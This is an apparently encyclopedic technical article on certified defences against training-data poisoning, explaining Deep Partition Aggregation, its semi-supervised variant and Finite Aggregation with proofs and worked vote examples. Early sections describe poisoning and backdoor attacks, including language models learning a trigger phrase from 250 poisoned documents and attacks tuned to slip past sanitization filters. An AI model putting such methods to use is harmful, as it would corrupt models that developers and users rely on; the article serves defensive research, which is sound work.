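# Deterministic ensemble defences against data poisoning: Deep Partition Aggregation, Finite Aggregation and related methods

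## What a certificate against poisoned training data promises

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training set, adding false examples or removing genuine ones, so that the trained model has faults the attacker chose. Developers run this risk whenever they train on data they did not produce themselves, such as web pages, user submissions or files from outside contractors.

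Partition ensembles defend against data poisoning by splitting the training set into many small fixed parts, training a separate model on each part, and having the models vote on the class of each new input. A poisoned sample can influence only the few models that learn from its part. A wide enough lead in the vote therefore proves that a certain number of poisoned samples could not have changed the result. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

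### Ways to poison a training set

Spam filters are a natural target for poisoning because anyone can contribute to their training data by sending an email. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked a simple linear classifier trained on the Enron dataset, a standard collection of genuine and junk email. Adding poisoned samples amounting to 3% of the training data raised the share of test emails it misclassified from 3% to 24%, even though the defender first removed samples that looked unusual. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, records several campaigns against a live system, in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would get through.

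The Enron attack used only insertion. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, regard insertion as probably the most practical threat. An outsider may need only a user account to insert samples. Someone with access to the stored data can also remove genuine samples or replace them with versions that have different content, a different label or both. Label flipping is a narrow form of replacement that changes only an email's label, from "spam" to "not spam". In the reverse case, clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the samples but somebody else labels them. In NIST's malware example, attackers can upload files to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the labels.

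A backdoor attack also involves the test input. The attacker uses poisoned samples to teach the model to associate a trigger with a chosen outcome, and later presents an input that contains the trigger. In the first such attack, from 2017, the attackers pasted a small patch, the trigger, onto some training images and relabelled those images as a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Since a backdoored model can behave normally on inputs without the trigger, ordinary testing may miss the backdoor.

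Language models are open to the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document was ordinary prose followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A defender who judged the danger by that percentage would badly underestimate it, but certificates are stated as a number of samples.

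### Why passing a test is weak evidence

The spam experiment also shows that a defence can look better than it is. Koh and colleagues studied five filters, and all five stopped every existing attack they tried. They then designed three new attacks with the filters in mind, and these got through. One method was to place the poisoned points close together, so that a filter that discards points far from their neighbours would keep them. For other kinds of filter, they searched for the most harmful points that would still fall within the filter's threshold. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than many real attackers would know. Koh and colleagues nevertheless warn that testing only against basic attacks can give "a false sense of security".

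Defences against altered test inputs have also been broken by new attacks, and over a longer period. NIST cites one study that circumvented 13 of them with attacks tailored to each. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, recount how a new attack cut the accuracy of the leading practical defence against sticker-like patches to 14% on the photo benchmark ImageNet. A good test result shows that known attacks fail, but not that future ones will.

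A certificate covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has thought of. Earlier guarantees concerned average accuracy and assumed that test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. The certificates here are pointwise, meaning that each one guarantees that no attack within the limit can change the prediction for a particular test input. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) recommends pointwise certificates for sensitive decisions about individuals, such as loans or parole, where it matters that nobody could have forced the outcome by tampering with the training data.

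The certificate applies to one fixed input, so it should be interpreted carefully when backdoors are involved. A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign with a trigger sticker on it, because that is a different input with its own vote and certificate.

### The size of an attack

To state a limit, one needs a way to measure how far a poisoned training set U lies from the original set T. The usual measure is the symmetric difference, meaning all samples that belong to one set and not to the other:

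r = (number of samples in T but not in U) + (number of samples in U but not in T).

The attack size r is the number of samples inserted plus the number removed. Replacing a sample counts as two, and so does flipping a label, because each removes one sample and inserts another.

The certified radius of a test input is the largest attack size that the certificate covers for that input. If the radius is 9, the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same after any nine insertions, any nine removals, or a mixture such as five insertions and four removals. The guarantee covers only four arbitrary replacements, not nine, because each replacement counts as one removal and one insertion, so five would total ten.

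Nine is a real figure. It comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, the paper that introduced the basic partition ensemble, DPA. They tested it on three image datasets that most later work has kept as yardsticks:

- MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-10, by the count of Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 small colour training images in 10 classes, with 5,000 images to a class.
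- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, and Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *GTSRB dataset*, supply them in series of 30 pictures of the same physical sign.

On CIFAR-10, DPA correctly classified at least half of the test images with a certified radius of 9 or more. A radius of 9 covers insertions equal to 0.018% of the training set, or replacements equal to 0.008%. In the same paper, Levine and Feizi present a variant that defends only against label flips, and they count each flip as one. The two methods' radii are therefore in different units, so comparing them requires knowing which unit a table uses.

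The definition does not require T to be clean, so a developer can compute a radius from data that an attacker has already poisoned. If the radius is 9 and the attack had size at most 9, then training on the clean set would have given the same prediction.

### From single certificates to accuracy figures

Published results summarise thousands of certificates in a few numbers. Five invented photographs of traffic signs are enough to show how.

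| Test input | True class | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | Stop | 12 |
| B | Give way | Give way | 9 |
| C | Stop | Stop | 4 |
| D | Speed limit 60 | Speed limit 60 | 0 |
| E | Speed limit 60 | Speed limit 80 | 15 |

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly when nobody has poisoned the training data. Here it is four out of five, or 80%.

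Certified accuracy at r, which Wang and colleagues call the "certified fraction", is the share of inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies at attack size r. It never rises as r grows. At r = 4 it is 60%, since A, B and C qualify. From r = 5 to r = 9 it is 40%, and from r = 10 to r = 12 only A qualifies. Input E has the largest radius of the five but never counts, because the ensemble misclassifies it. Its certificate is valid, but it guarantees that the prediction will stay wrong. Rosenfeld explains that certificates of this type concern whether a prediction stays the same, and that the model would have made a certified mistake even without the attacker.

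The median certified radius is the largest r at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, set the convention of treating a misclassified input's radius as minus infinity, which ranks it below all the others. In the example, the five values in order are then minus infinity, 0, 4, 9 and 12, so the median is 4. Taking the median of the last column as it stands would give 9, because it would include the radius of 15 for E, which is misclassified. A classifier that gets fewer than half of its test inputs right has no median certified radius.

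All these figures assume that the attacker can use the full budget separately against each test input. Certified accuracy of 40% at r = 9 means that A and B are still classified correctly even if the attacker prepares one poisoned training set against A and a different one against B. C and D count as failures under the same assumption. In practice a developer usually trains once, so the attacker has only one poisoned set for all the test inputs, and the nine samples that would overturn C may leave D unchanged. Collective certified accuracy is the accuracy guaranteed against a single poisoned set. It can be higher than the per-input figure and is never lower.

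A radius is also only a lower bound on the size of attack needed to change a prediction. An input with radius 4 may well withstand an attack of size 40, even if no one can prove it.

### Voting over altered copies

The proofs come from randomised smoothing, a defence against attackers who alter the test input. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the input, has a model classify each one, and returns the class with the most votes. An attack that affects only a limited share of the copies can change only that share of the votes. In the version that led to partition ensembles, Levine and Feizi kept a different random 45 of the 784 pixels in each copy of an MNIST image and blanked out the rest. If an attacker changes 8 pixels, about 38% of all possible copies contain at least one of them. A class that wins more than about 88% of the copies therefore keeps its majority whatever values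 the attacker gives those pixels. With this setting, they classified 96.7% of the test images correctly and certified at least half against any change of 8 pixels. The attack they tried against the same model needed a median of 31 pixels, well above the 8 covered by the proof.

Defences against altered inputs can be extended to poisoning by treating the training set as another input. Rosenfeld and his co-authors proposed altering the training data at random and voting over the resulting models, and they worked this out for flipped labels. Training a new model on each of thousands of altered datasets would take too much computation, so they used a linear classifier on fixed features, for which they could calculate the outcome directly. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi returned to ablation, hiding training samples instead of pixels, so that each model sees only a small part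 of the training set. They replaced random selection with a fixed rule that assigns every sample to one of a set of disjoint groups. One model trains on each group, so inserting or removing a sample can change at most one vote.

A 784-pixel image has about 4 × 10^73 possible copies that keep only 45 pixels. That is too many to check, so the defender samples about 10,000 and estimates the vote, which gives the certificate a small probability of error. A derandomised method restricts the possible copies to a list short enough to evaluate completely. In their work on patches, Levine and Feizi kept one vertical band of pixels at a time, so the number of copies equals the image's width in pixels. Because the defender can evaluate every copy, the vote count and the certificate are exact.

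For training sets, using fixed groups instead of random samples weakens the guarantee only slightly. Levine and Feizi considered a label-flipping attack on a dataset the size of MNIST, where each model is trained on 50 labels and the attacker flips 200. If every model drew its 50 labels independently at random, an expected 15.4% of the models would receive at least one flipped label. With 1,200 fixed groups, each flip lands in a different group in the worst case, so the attack affects 200 of the 1,200 models, or 16.7%. The winning class therefore needs a slightly larger lead to be safe, but the defender needs only 1,200 models and has no sampling error to allow for.

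## Splitting the data and certifying the vote: Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) takes a training set T, a learning algorithm, a number k and a hash function h, which is a fixed rule that turns any sample into a whole number. The learning algorithm can be any deterministic method of training a classifier. Levine and Feizi used convolutional neural networks, and their procedure has six steps:

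1. Compute h(t) for every sample t, divide it by k, and put the sample into the partition whose number is the remainder.
2. Sort the samples within each partition by their content.
3. Set the random seed for each partition to a fixed value.
4. Train one base model on each partition, using no other data.
5. For a new input, collect one vote from each of the k models and return the class with the most votes.
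6. If several classes tie for first place, return the one with the lowest index, meaning the lowest number in the list of classes.

For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixels add up to 81,237 goes into partition 37, because 37 is the remainder after dividing by 50. The sums range far beyond k, so the remainders are spread fairly evenly and the partitions are of similar size. Traffic sign pictures vary in size, and the models train on resized copies. Levine and Feizi compute the hash from the original pictures, so that the certificate applies to the data an attacker would alter.

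Sorting is necessary because neural networks train on small batches of samples, so the same samples in a different order produce a different network. Levine and Feizi sort by pixel values, then by label. The seed fixes the remaining random choices, such as the starting weights and the image crops used in training.

The proof holds for any fixed seed, but giving each partition its own seed usually makes the ensemble more accurate. Levine and Feizi use the partition's number as its seed. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, this gave a clean accuracy of 95.85%, against 95.33% when all the models shared one seed. They suggest that models with the same seed make more of the same mistakes, perhaps because they all crop their images in the same pattern. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the models make.

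The tie rule makes the prediction well defined when two classes have the same number of votes. It can also add one to the certified radius, because the predicted class wins ties against classes with a higher index.

### Why the hash need not be secret

The hash value of a sample must depend only on that sample's content. An untouched sample then stays in its partition even if the attacker inserts or removes other samples or the order of the data changes.

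An attacker who knows the hash can choose the partition for each poisoned image. With 50 partitions, the attacker can reach any of them by brightening one dark pixel by at most 49 levels. The guarantee still holds because the proof already assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned sample lands in a different partition and gives the attacker control of that model's vote. Keeping the hash secret would make some attacks less efficient but would not raise any certified radius. Even without knowing the hash, an attacker who inserts nine samples into 50 equally likely partitions would hit nine different ones about 47% of the time.

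Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, likewise assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm perfectly, so a defence cannot depend on keeping the algorithm secret. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish attackers who know the learner's random choices from attackers who do not. Using a method inspired by DPA, they prove that certified learning is possible even against attackers who know these choices, provided that the number of altered samples grows more slowly than the training set.

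Flooding a single partition does not help the attacker either. A hundred identical copies of one poisoned image have the same hash value, so they all go to the same model. Wang and colleagues treat the training set as a multiset, in which every copy counts, so this attack has size 100 but changes at most one vote.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses MD5, a standard hash function that scrambles its input much more thoroughly than a pixel sum. The proof holds for either hash. An uneven hash leaves some models with too little data, which lowers accuracy and may shrink the vote margins, but the certificates remain valid.

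### The radius and its proof

Suppose the ensemble trained on T assigns class c to some input. Write n_c for the number of votes for c, and n_c′ for the number of votes for a rival class c′. The certified radius R for this input is

R = ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + [c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋.

The term [c′ < c] equals 1 if the rival has a lower index than c, and 0 otherwise. The formula adds one vote to every rival that would win a tie against c, subtracts the largest resulting rival count from the count for c, halves the difference and rounds down (⌊ ⌋).

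To prove that the radius is valid, let U be any training set that differs from T by an attack of size r, where r is at most R.

Each sample has one hash value, so it belongs to one partition. A partition differs between T and U only if it contains one of the r samples the attacker inserted or removed, so at most r partitions differ.

Training is deterministic and does not depend on sample order. An unchanged partition therefore produces the same model and the same vote, so at most r votes differ.

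The attacker does the most damage by changing a vote for c into a vote for a rival c′, which lowers n_c by one and raises n_c′ by one. So r changed votes narrow the gap between c and any rival by at most 2r.

By the definition of R, n_c originally exceeded n_c′ + [c′ < c] by at least 2R ≥ 2r for every rival c′. After the attack, c therefore still has at least n_c′ + [c′ < c] votes, where n_c′ is now the rival's new count. So c is strictly ahead of every rival with a lower index and at least level with every rival with a higher one. Since ties go to the lower index, the prediction is still c.

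The argument does not depend on images, neural networks or the distribution of the data. Gosch and colleagues point out that the samples need not even be independent. The argument requires only that altering one object cannot move another into a different partition.

R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote counts alone. If R + 1 models switch from c to its closest rival, the rival wins, and the counts cannot rule out that R + 1 poisoned samples could cause this. In practice, one poisoned sample often doesn't change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) obtains larger radii against label flips by using knowledge of how the base models learn.

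### Fifty votes, counted twice

Suppose that in an ensemble of 50 models, 30 vote for class 3, 12 for class 5 and 8 for class 1. Class 5 has a higher index than class 3, so its count remains 12. Class 1 has a lower index, so its count becomes 9. The largest rival count is 12, so the certified radius is half of 30 − 12, which is 9.

If the rivals' votes are swapped, class 1 has 12 votes and class 5 has 8. Class 1 would win a tie with class 3, so its count is raised to 13. Half of 30 − 13 is 8.5, which rounds down to a radius of 8. The table shows how the votes change in both cases as an attacker turns votes for class 3 into votes for the rival with 12.

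| Votes turned | Class 3 | Rival | Winner if the rival is class 5 | Winner if the rival is class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 12 | Class 3 | Class 3 |
| 8 | 22 | 20 | Class 3 | Class 3 |
| 9 | 21 | 21 | Class 3 | Class 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | Class 5 | Class 1 |

To make class 5 win, the attacker has to change the votes of at least ten models. Changing nine votes from class 3 to class 5 ties the two classes at 21, and the tenth vote can come from either class 3 or class 1. Changing one of the eight class 1 votes to class 5 narrows the gap by one instead of two, so an attacker who changes two or more of them needs more than ten changed votes in total. A poisoned sample is wasted if it goes to a model that already votes for class 5 or one that another poisoned sample has already turned.

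When two rival classes have equal votes, the tie-breaking correction has to be applied before the runner-up is chosen. With 26 votes for class 3 and 12 each for classes 1 and 5, the correct radius is 6, because class 1 wins ties against class 3 and so counts as 13. A program that picks the runner-up first and corrects for ties afterwards might pick class 5 and report a radius of 7. That would be too high, because changing seven votes could tie classes 3 and 1 at 19, and class 1 would win.

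*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses a simpler and slightly stricter condition. It allows any deterministic way of breaking ties and requires a lead of at least 2r + 1 votes to certify r changes. Under this condition the radius is 8 in both versions of the example, which is valid but one smaller than necessary in the first.

The number of models also limits the radius. If all 50 vote for the class with the lowest index, the radius is 25, but if they all vote for class 3, it is 24, because ties go to the class with the lower index. A larger k raises this limit but gives each model less training data.

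### How a build can void the proof

The radius formula uses only vote counts, so software can output plausible certificates for an ensemble that violates the theorem's conditions. The fault will not show up in the ensemble's accuracy. Three such mistakes are easy to make.

Assigning samples by their position in the file is unsafe because deleting one sample can change every partition. Suppose a developer puts line 1 into partition 1, line 2 into partition 2, and so on, starting again after line 50. The partitions are disjoint and equal in size, just like DPA partitions. If an attacker deletes the first line, however, every later sample moves into a different partition. This changes all 50 training sets, and so perhaps all 50 votes. Shuffling the file with a fixed seed and cutting it into 50 pieces has the same flaw, because the result of the shuffle depends on the number of samples and their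 original order. Assigning each sample by a hash of its content avoids this flaw. It is also safe against attackers who can reorder the altered training set, as Gao and colleagues allow in their model.

A fixed seed does not guarantee that training is deterministic. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Graphics processors often split a sum among many parallel units and add the parts in whatever order they arrive. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of a small graph network with such operations. All the models ended with different weights, although their losses were similar.

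Nondeterministic training breaks the step of the proof in which an unchanged partition yields an unchanged vote. Suppose the certificate gives a radius of 9 in the 30-vote example, but retraining on the same data can switch three votes from class 3 to class 5. Nine poisoned samples and three chance changes could then switch 12 votes, more than enough to change the prediction. Two runs on clean data could also disagree, so there would be no single clean prediction for the certificate to protect.

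PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the software library that Levine and Feizi used, lists several sources of variation that remain after a developer sets the seed. One is a feature that times several methods of computing a convolution and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs. Another is attention, a core operation in modern language models. Three of PyTorch's four implementations of attention compute gradients nondeterministically by default. PyTorch has a setting that enforces deterministic operations, but in its warn-only mode these three implementations issue a warning and still run the nondeterministic code.

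Even the strict setting does not guarantee the same results across platforms or PyTorch releases. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), models trained on two types of graphics processor can be about equally accurate and yet give very different predictions. A developer who trains half the base models on one type and half on another can still meet the theorem's conditions, but only if the assignment of partitions to machines is fixed in advance. If a scheduler sends each job to whichever machine is free, the vote depends on machine availability as well as the data.

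Determinism can slow computation. In the graph network experiment, training took 0.48 seconds with deterministic operations and 0.18 seconds without them. The slowdown depends heavily on the software, though, and need not be large even for very large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal performance loss from the deterministic routines that the language model's developers wrote for training and running it.

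The third mistake is to let information from the whole training set reach every model. Image classifiers usually rescale their inputs with normalisation constants, such as the average pixel value and its spread. If a developer computes these constants on all 50,000 images, one inserted image slightly changes the inputs to every base model. This matters little in ordinary use, but here it means that one poisoned image can affect every vote. Levine and Feizi found this error in the existing code for their baseline network and corrected it by computing separate constants for each partition.

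The same reasoning applies to anything else a developer derives from the whole untrusted dataset. An outlier filter applied before the split may use a threshold that depends on every sample, so one insertion could change which samples it removes from many partitions. Tuning the learning rate on the full dataset creates a similar dependence. Constants from a trusted outside source are harmless because the attacker cannot change them.

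One practical test can catch all three mistakes. The developer adds one sample, shuffles the file, retrains the ensemble and compares the weights with those from the first run. At most one model should differ, and the others should match bit for bit. A failure proves that something is wrong, but a rare fault might not show up in one run.

### Trusting the images and splitting only the labels

Sometimes an attacker can change labels but not samples. For example, a hospital might keep its scans in a secure archive and pay an outside firm to label them. For this case, Levine and Feizi propose Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), in which every base model learns from all the unlabelled samples but uses only the labels in its own partition. Gosch and colleagues state the general rule that base models may share any data known to be clean, as long as the data an attacker could poison go to separate partitions.

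Levine and Feizi remove the labels from the training images and sort the images by pixel values. They then assign the sorted images to the k partitions in rotation, with the first image in partition 1, the second in partition 2, and so on. Unlike the faulty assignment by file position, this method is sound here because the attacker cannot add, remove or alter any image, so the sorted list is the same before and after the attack. If the attacker could insert even one image, every later image would move to a different partition and the certificate would no longer hold.

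The next step is to train a neural network on all the images, without their labels, to turn each image into a short list of informative features. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Levine and Feizi used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. They ran this compute-intensive step only once. Each base model was then a linear classifier on top of the shared features, trained with the labels of one partition. The feature network has to be deterministic too, since every vote depends on it.

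A label flip changes the labels in one partition and therefore at most one vote. The formula for the radius is the same as before, but the radius is now measured in flipped labels. The theorem assumes that no image occurs twice in the training set with different labels. If an image does, a developer can treat all its labels as a single item, and any change to that item counts as one flip.

Sorting produces partitions of equal size, while a hash leaves some larger than others. Equal sizes help because training samples bring diminishing returns, so moving ten samples from one model to another usually hurts the first model more than it helps the second. On MNIST with 1,200 partitions, sorting gave a median certified radius of 485 flips, against 460 with the hash. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, the difference was small, at 392 against 387.

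The following table gives the main results of SS-DPA. The ceiling, half the number of models, is the largest radius any input could have.

| Dataset | Partitions (k) | Average labels per model | Median certified radius (flips) | Ceiling | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 485 | 600 | 95.62% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 645 | 1,500 | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 90.89% |
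| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 124 | 125 | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 500 | 89.02% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 25 | 25 | 97.09% |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 176 | 200 | 95.80% |

The figure of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 is about 0.8% of the labels. The best earlier certificate came from Rosenfeld and colleagues, who vote over randomly flipped labels and reached a median of 175. Both teams used SimCLR features and linear classifiers on this dataset, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The gap is wider on MNIST, with a median of 645 flips against fewer than 200, but the two teams used different features there. Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 components from a standard statistical method, while Levine and Feizi trained a deep network to recognise how far an image had been rotated. Some of the difference probably comes from the better features rather than the partitions.

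The shared features also explain most of the difference between SS-DPA and plain DPA. With 1,000 partitions of CIFAR-10, each containing about 50 labelled images, the average base model classified 23.20% of test images correctly in plain DPA and 75.83% with the shared features. The rule for assigning samples contributes much less. A label flip has attack size two in plain DPA, but the hash that assigns samples is a pixel sum, which does not depend on the label, so a flipped sample stays in its partition and can change only one vote. An input with a DPA radius of 9 under this hash is therefore safe against nine label flips, although the general theorem guarantees only four.

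SS-DPA does not protect against an attacker who can alter the images, because a single poisoned image could change the feature network and, through it, every base model. That rules out SS-DPA for data collected from the open web, where outsiders supply the images as well as the labels. Its median of 392 label flips therefore does not make it a stronger defence than plain DPA.

### One label per model

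Levine and Feizi took the idea to its limit on a small task that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used earlier, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. MNIST has 13,007 training images of these digits. Levine and Feizi made 13,007 partitions, so each base model received exactly one label.

A model with a single label can work because clustering the unlabelled images produces two groups that correspond closely to the two digits. Levine and Feizi used 2-means clustering, which finds two centre points and assigns each image to the nearer one. Each base model votes for the label of its one labelled image if the test image is in the same cluster, and for the other digit otherwise.

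The labels only determine which cluster is the 1s and which is the 7s. All 13,007 models are in effect voting on that one question, so every test image has the same margin and the same certified radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. The largest possible radius with this many models is 6,503. The radius formula implies that 12,456 models voted for the winning side and 551 for the other.

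Clean accuracy was 95.5%, and certified accuracy stayed at 95.5% up to 5,952 label flips. On the same task, Rosenfeld and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and reported certified accuracy for up to 2,000 flips, where their best result was below 70%. Their features came from a network trained with the labels of the other eight digits, whereas the clustering used no labels.

The method works only when the classes form separate clusters before anyone has labelled them, and few tasks are this easy. The 4.5% of test images that fall into the wrong cluster stay misclassified however many correct labels the developer collects. Because all the predictions share the same radius, they also fail together. With 5,953 well-chosen label flips, an attacker could swap the names of the two clusters and reduce accuracy from 95.5% to 4.5%.

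## Reusing each sample in several models: Finite Aggregation

DPA's certificate has to assume that every poisoned sample turns a vote for the predicted class into a vote for its closest rival. Finite Aggregation (FA), which Wang and colleagues developed from DPA, gives the attacker less choice over which models to corrupt. Each sample trains d models instead of one, so an attacker who poisons a partition affects a fixed set of d models. Some of them may already vote for the rival, and poisoning those gains the attacker nothing. The defender can account for this by checking how each set votes, and can often certify a larger radius as a result. FA requires training d times as many models as DPA.

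### Split, spread and vote

FA changes DPA's procedure in three places:

1. **Split.** Hash each sample's content, as in DPA, but sort the training set into kd partitions instead of k.
2. **Spread.** Send each partition to d of the kd base models.
3. **Vote.** Train each model on the d partitions it receives, and take a plurality vote of all kd models. Ties still go to the class with the lowest index.

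The spreading rule uses a list of d offsets, which are distinct whole numbers from 0 to kd − 1. Partition j goes to the models numbered j plus each offset, modulo kd (the count restarts at 0 after kd − 1). Wang and colleagues draw the offsets once, from a pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed. The list does not depend on the training data, so poisoning cannot change it, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows it.

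With k = 3 and d = 3, there are nine partitions and nine models. The table shows the assignment for the offsets 0, 1 and 3.

| Number | The partition with this number goes to models | The model with this number trains on partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 6, 8 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 8 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 5 |
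| 6 | 0, 6, 7 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 7 | 1, 7, 8 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 8 | 5, 7, 8 |

Each partition holds about a ninth of the data, so a model with three partitions trains on about a third. In general, a model trains on d of the kd partitions, which is 1/k of the data on average, as in DPA. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 16, the 800 partitions hold about 62 images each, and each model trains on about 1,000 images. A poisoned image reaches 16 of the 800 models, or 2% of the vote, the same share as one of the 50 models in DPA.

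With d = 1, there are k partitions, each going to a single model, and FA is the same as DPA. Any list of d different offsets gives every model the same number of partitions, but some lists are useless. With the offsets 0, 3 and 6, partitions 0, 3 and 6 would each go to models 0, 3 and 6. Those three models would have identical training data, and the ensemble would be DPA with every model trained three times.

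All the conditions for a valid DPA certificate, such as deterministic training, apply here too.

### What one poisoned sample can cost

Suppose the ensemble predicts class c and the attacker wants class c′ to win. Inserting or removing one sample changes one partition, j, so only the d models that use partition j can change their votes. In the worst case, all d vote for c′ afterwards. Each model that switches from c to c′ narrows the gap between the two classes by two votes, and each that switches from another class narrows it by one. Models that already voted for c′ leave the gap unchanged.

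Write a_j for the number of these d models that originally voted for c, and b_j for the number that voted for c′. The most that poisoning partition j can cost is

L_j = 2a_j + (d − a_j − b_j) = d + a_j − b_j votes.

Wang and colleagues state the result in shares of the vote. Their normalised margin is the gap divided by kd, the total number of votes. Dividing L_j by kd shows that a poisoned sample in partition j reduces the normalised margin by at most

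(1/k) × (1 + a_j/d − b_j/d).

The two fractions are the shares of c and c′ among the d models that use partition j. If all d vote for c, the expression is 2/k, the same as the effect of one changed vote in DPA. If they split evenly between c and c′, it is only 1/k.

An attack of size r changes at most r partitions. The total loss is at most the sum of their separate losses, and that sum is largest when the attacker chooses the r partitions with the largest values of L_j. Let p_c and p_c′ be the shares of all kd votes that go to c and c′. The prediction is safe against every attack of size r if, for every rival c′,

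(1/k) × (sum of the r largest values of 1 + a_j/d − b_j/d) ≤ p_c − p_c′ − [c′ < c]/(kd).

The last term is DPA's tie correction, which equals one vote out of kd when the rival has the lower index. If the condition holds for every rival, the prediction remains c, by the same reasoning as in DPA.

Adding up the losses is safe because none of them is negative. A model that uses two poisoned partitions can change its vote only once but is counted twice, so the sum is never less than the actual damage.

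### Computing the radius

It is easiest to program the certificate in whole votes, without dividing by kd. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, give it in this form and call L_j the "poisoning power" of a partition. For one test input, the computation runs as follows:

1. Collect the kd votes, count them by class and find the predicted class c.
2. For a rival c′, compute the gap G = n_c − n_c′ − [c′ < c], where n_c and n_c′ are the vote counts.
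3. For every partition j, look up the d models that use it and compute L_j = d + a_j − b_j.
4. Sort these kd values from largest to smallest.
5. Add them up from the top for as long as the running total does not exceed G. The number of values added is the radius against c′.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other rival. The smallest result is the certified radius.

In FA, unlike in DPA, the closest rival after the tie correction does not always give the smallest radius, as *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out in adapting the certificate to a defence that partitions pixels instead of training samples. Suppose that d = 16 and that, after the tie correction, the runner-up trails by 60 votes and a third class by 70. On each of the partitions most useful to the attacker, 10 of the 16 models vote for the winner, 6 for the runner-up and none for the third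 class. Poisoning one of these partitions reduces the winner's lead over the runner-up by at most 16 + 10 − 6 = 20 votes, so three poisoned samples cannot make the runner-up win. The lead over the third class can fall by up to 26 votes per partition, so three samples could reduce it by 78, which is more than 70. The certified radius is therefore 2, but a program that checked only the runner-up would report 3.

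Two implementation details can shift the result by one. Rezaei and colleagues' pseudocode returns the number of poisoned samples the attacker would need, which is one more than the certified radius. A program that works with fractions may also have to compare two numbers that are equal in theory but differ slightly after rounding, a problem that counting in whole votes avoids.

### A vote of twelve models

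Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with an invented example. Half the models vote for the correct class, "cat", and the other half split their votes equally among dog, deer and bird.

In DPA with k = 6, cat gets three votes and each rival gets one. One poisoned sample can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, which leaves cat and dog tied at two. The prediction then stays cat only if cat has the lower class index.

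FA with k = 6 and d = 2 has twelve models. In this example, six vote for cat and two each for dog, deer and bird, in the order cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, then the same again. Each partition goes to two consecutively numbered models, with model 0 following model 11, so it feeds one model that votes for cat and one that does not. The amount by which poisoning a partition can reduce cat's lead over dog depends on how the second model votes.

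| Votes of the partition's two models | Number of partitions | Most votes lost against dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 4 | 2 |
| Cat and deer | 4 | 3 |
| Cat and bird | 4 | 3 |

Cat leads dog by 4 votes out of 12. The most damaging single poisoned sample removes one cat vote and adds two dog votes, cutting the lead by 3. Cat then has five votes and dog has four, so cat wins whatever the order of the classes. In DPA the lead was the same share of the vote, 2 out of 6, but one poisoned sample could remove all of it.

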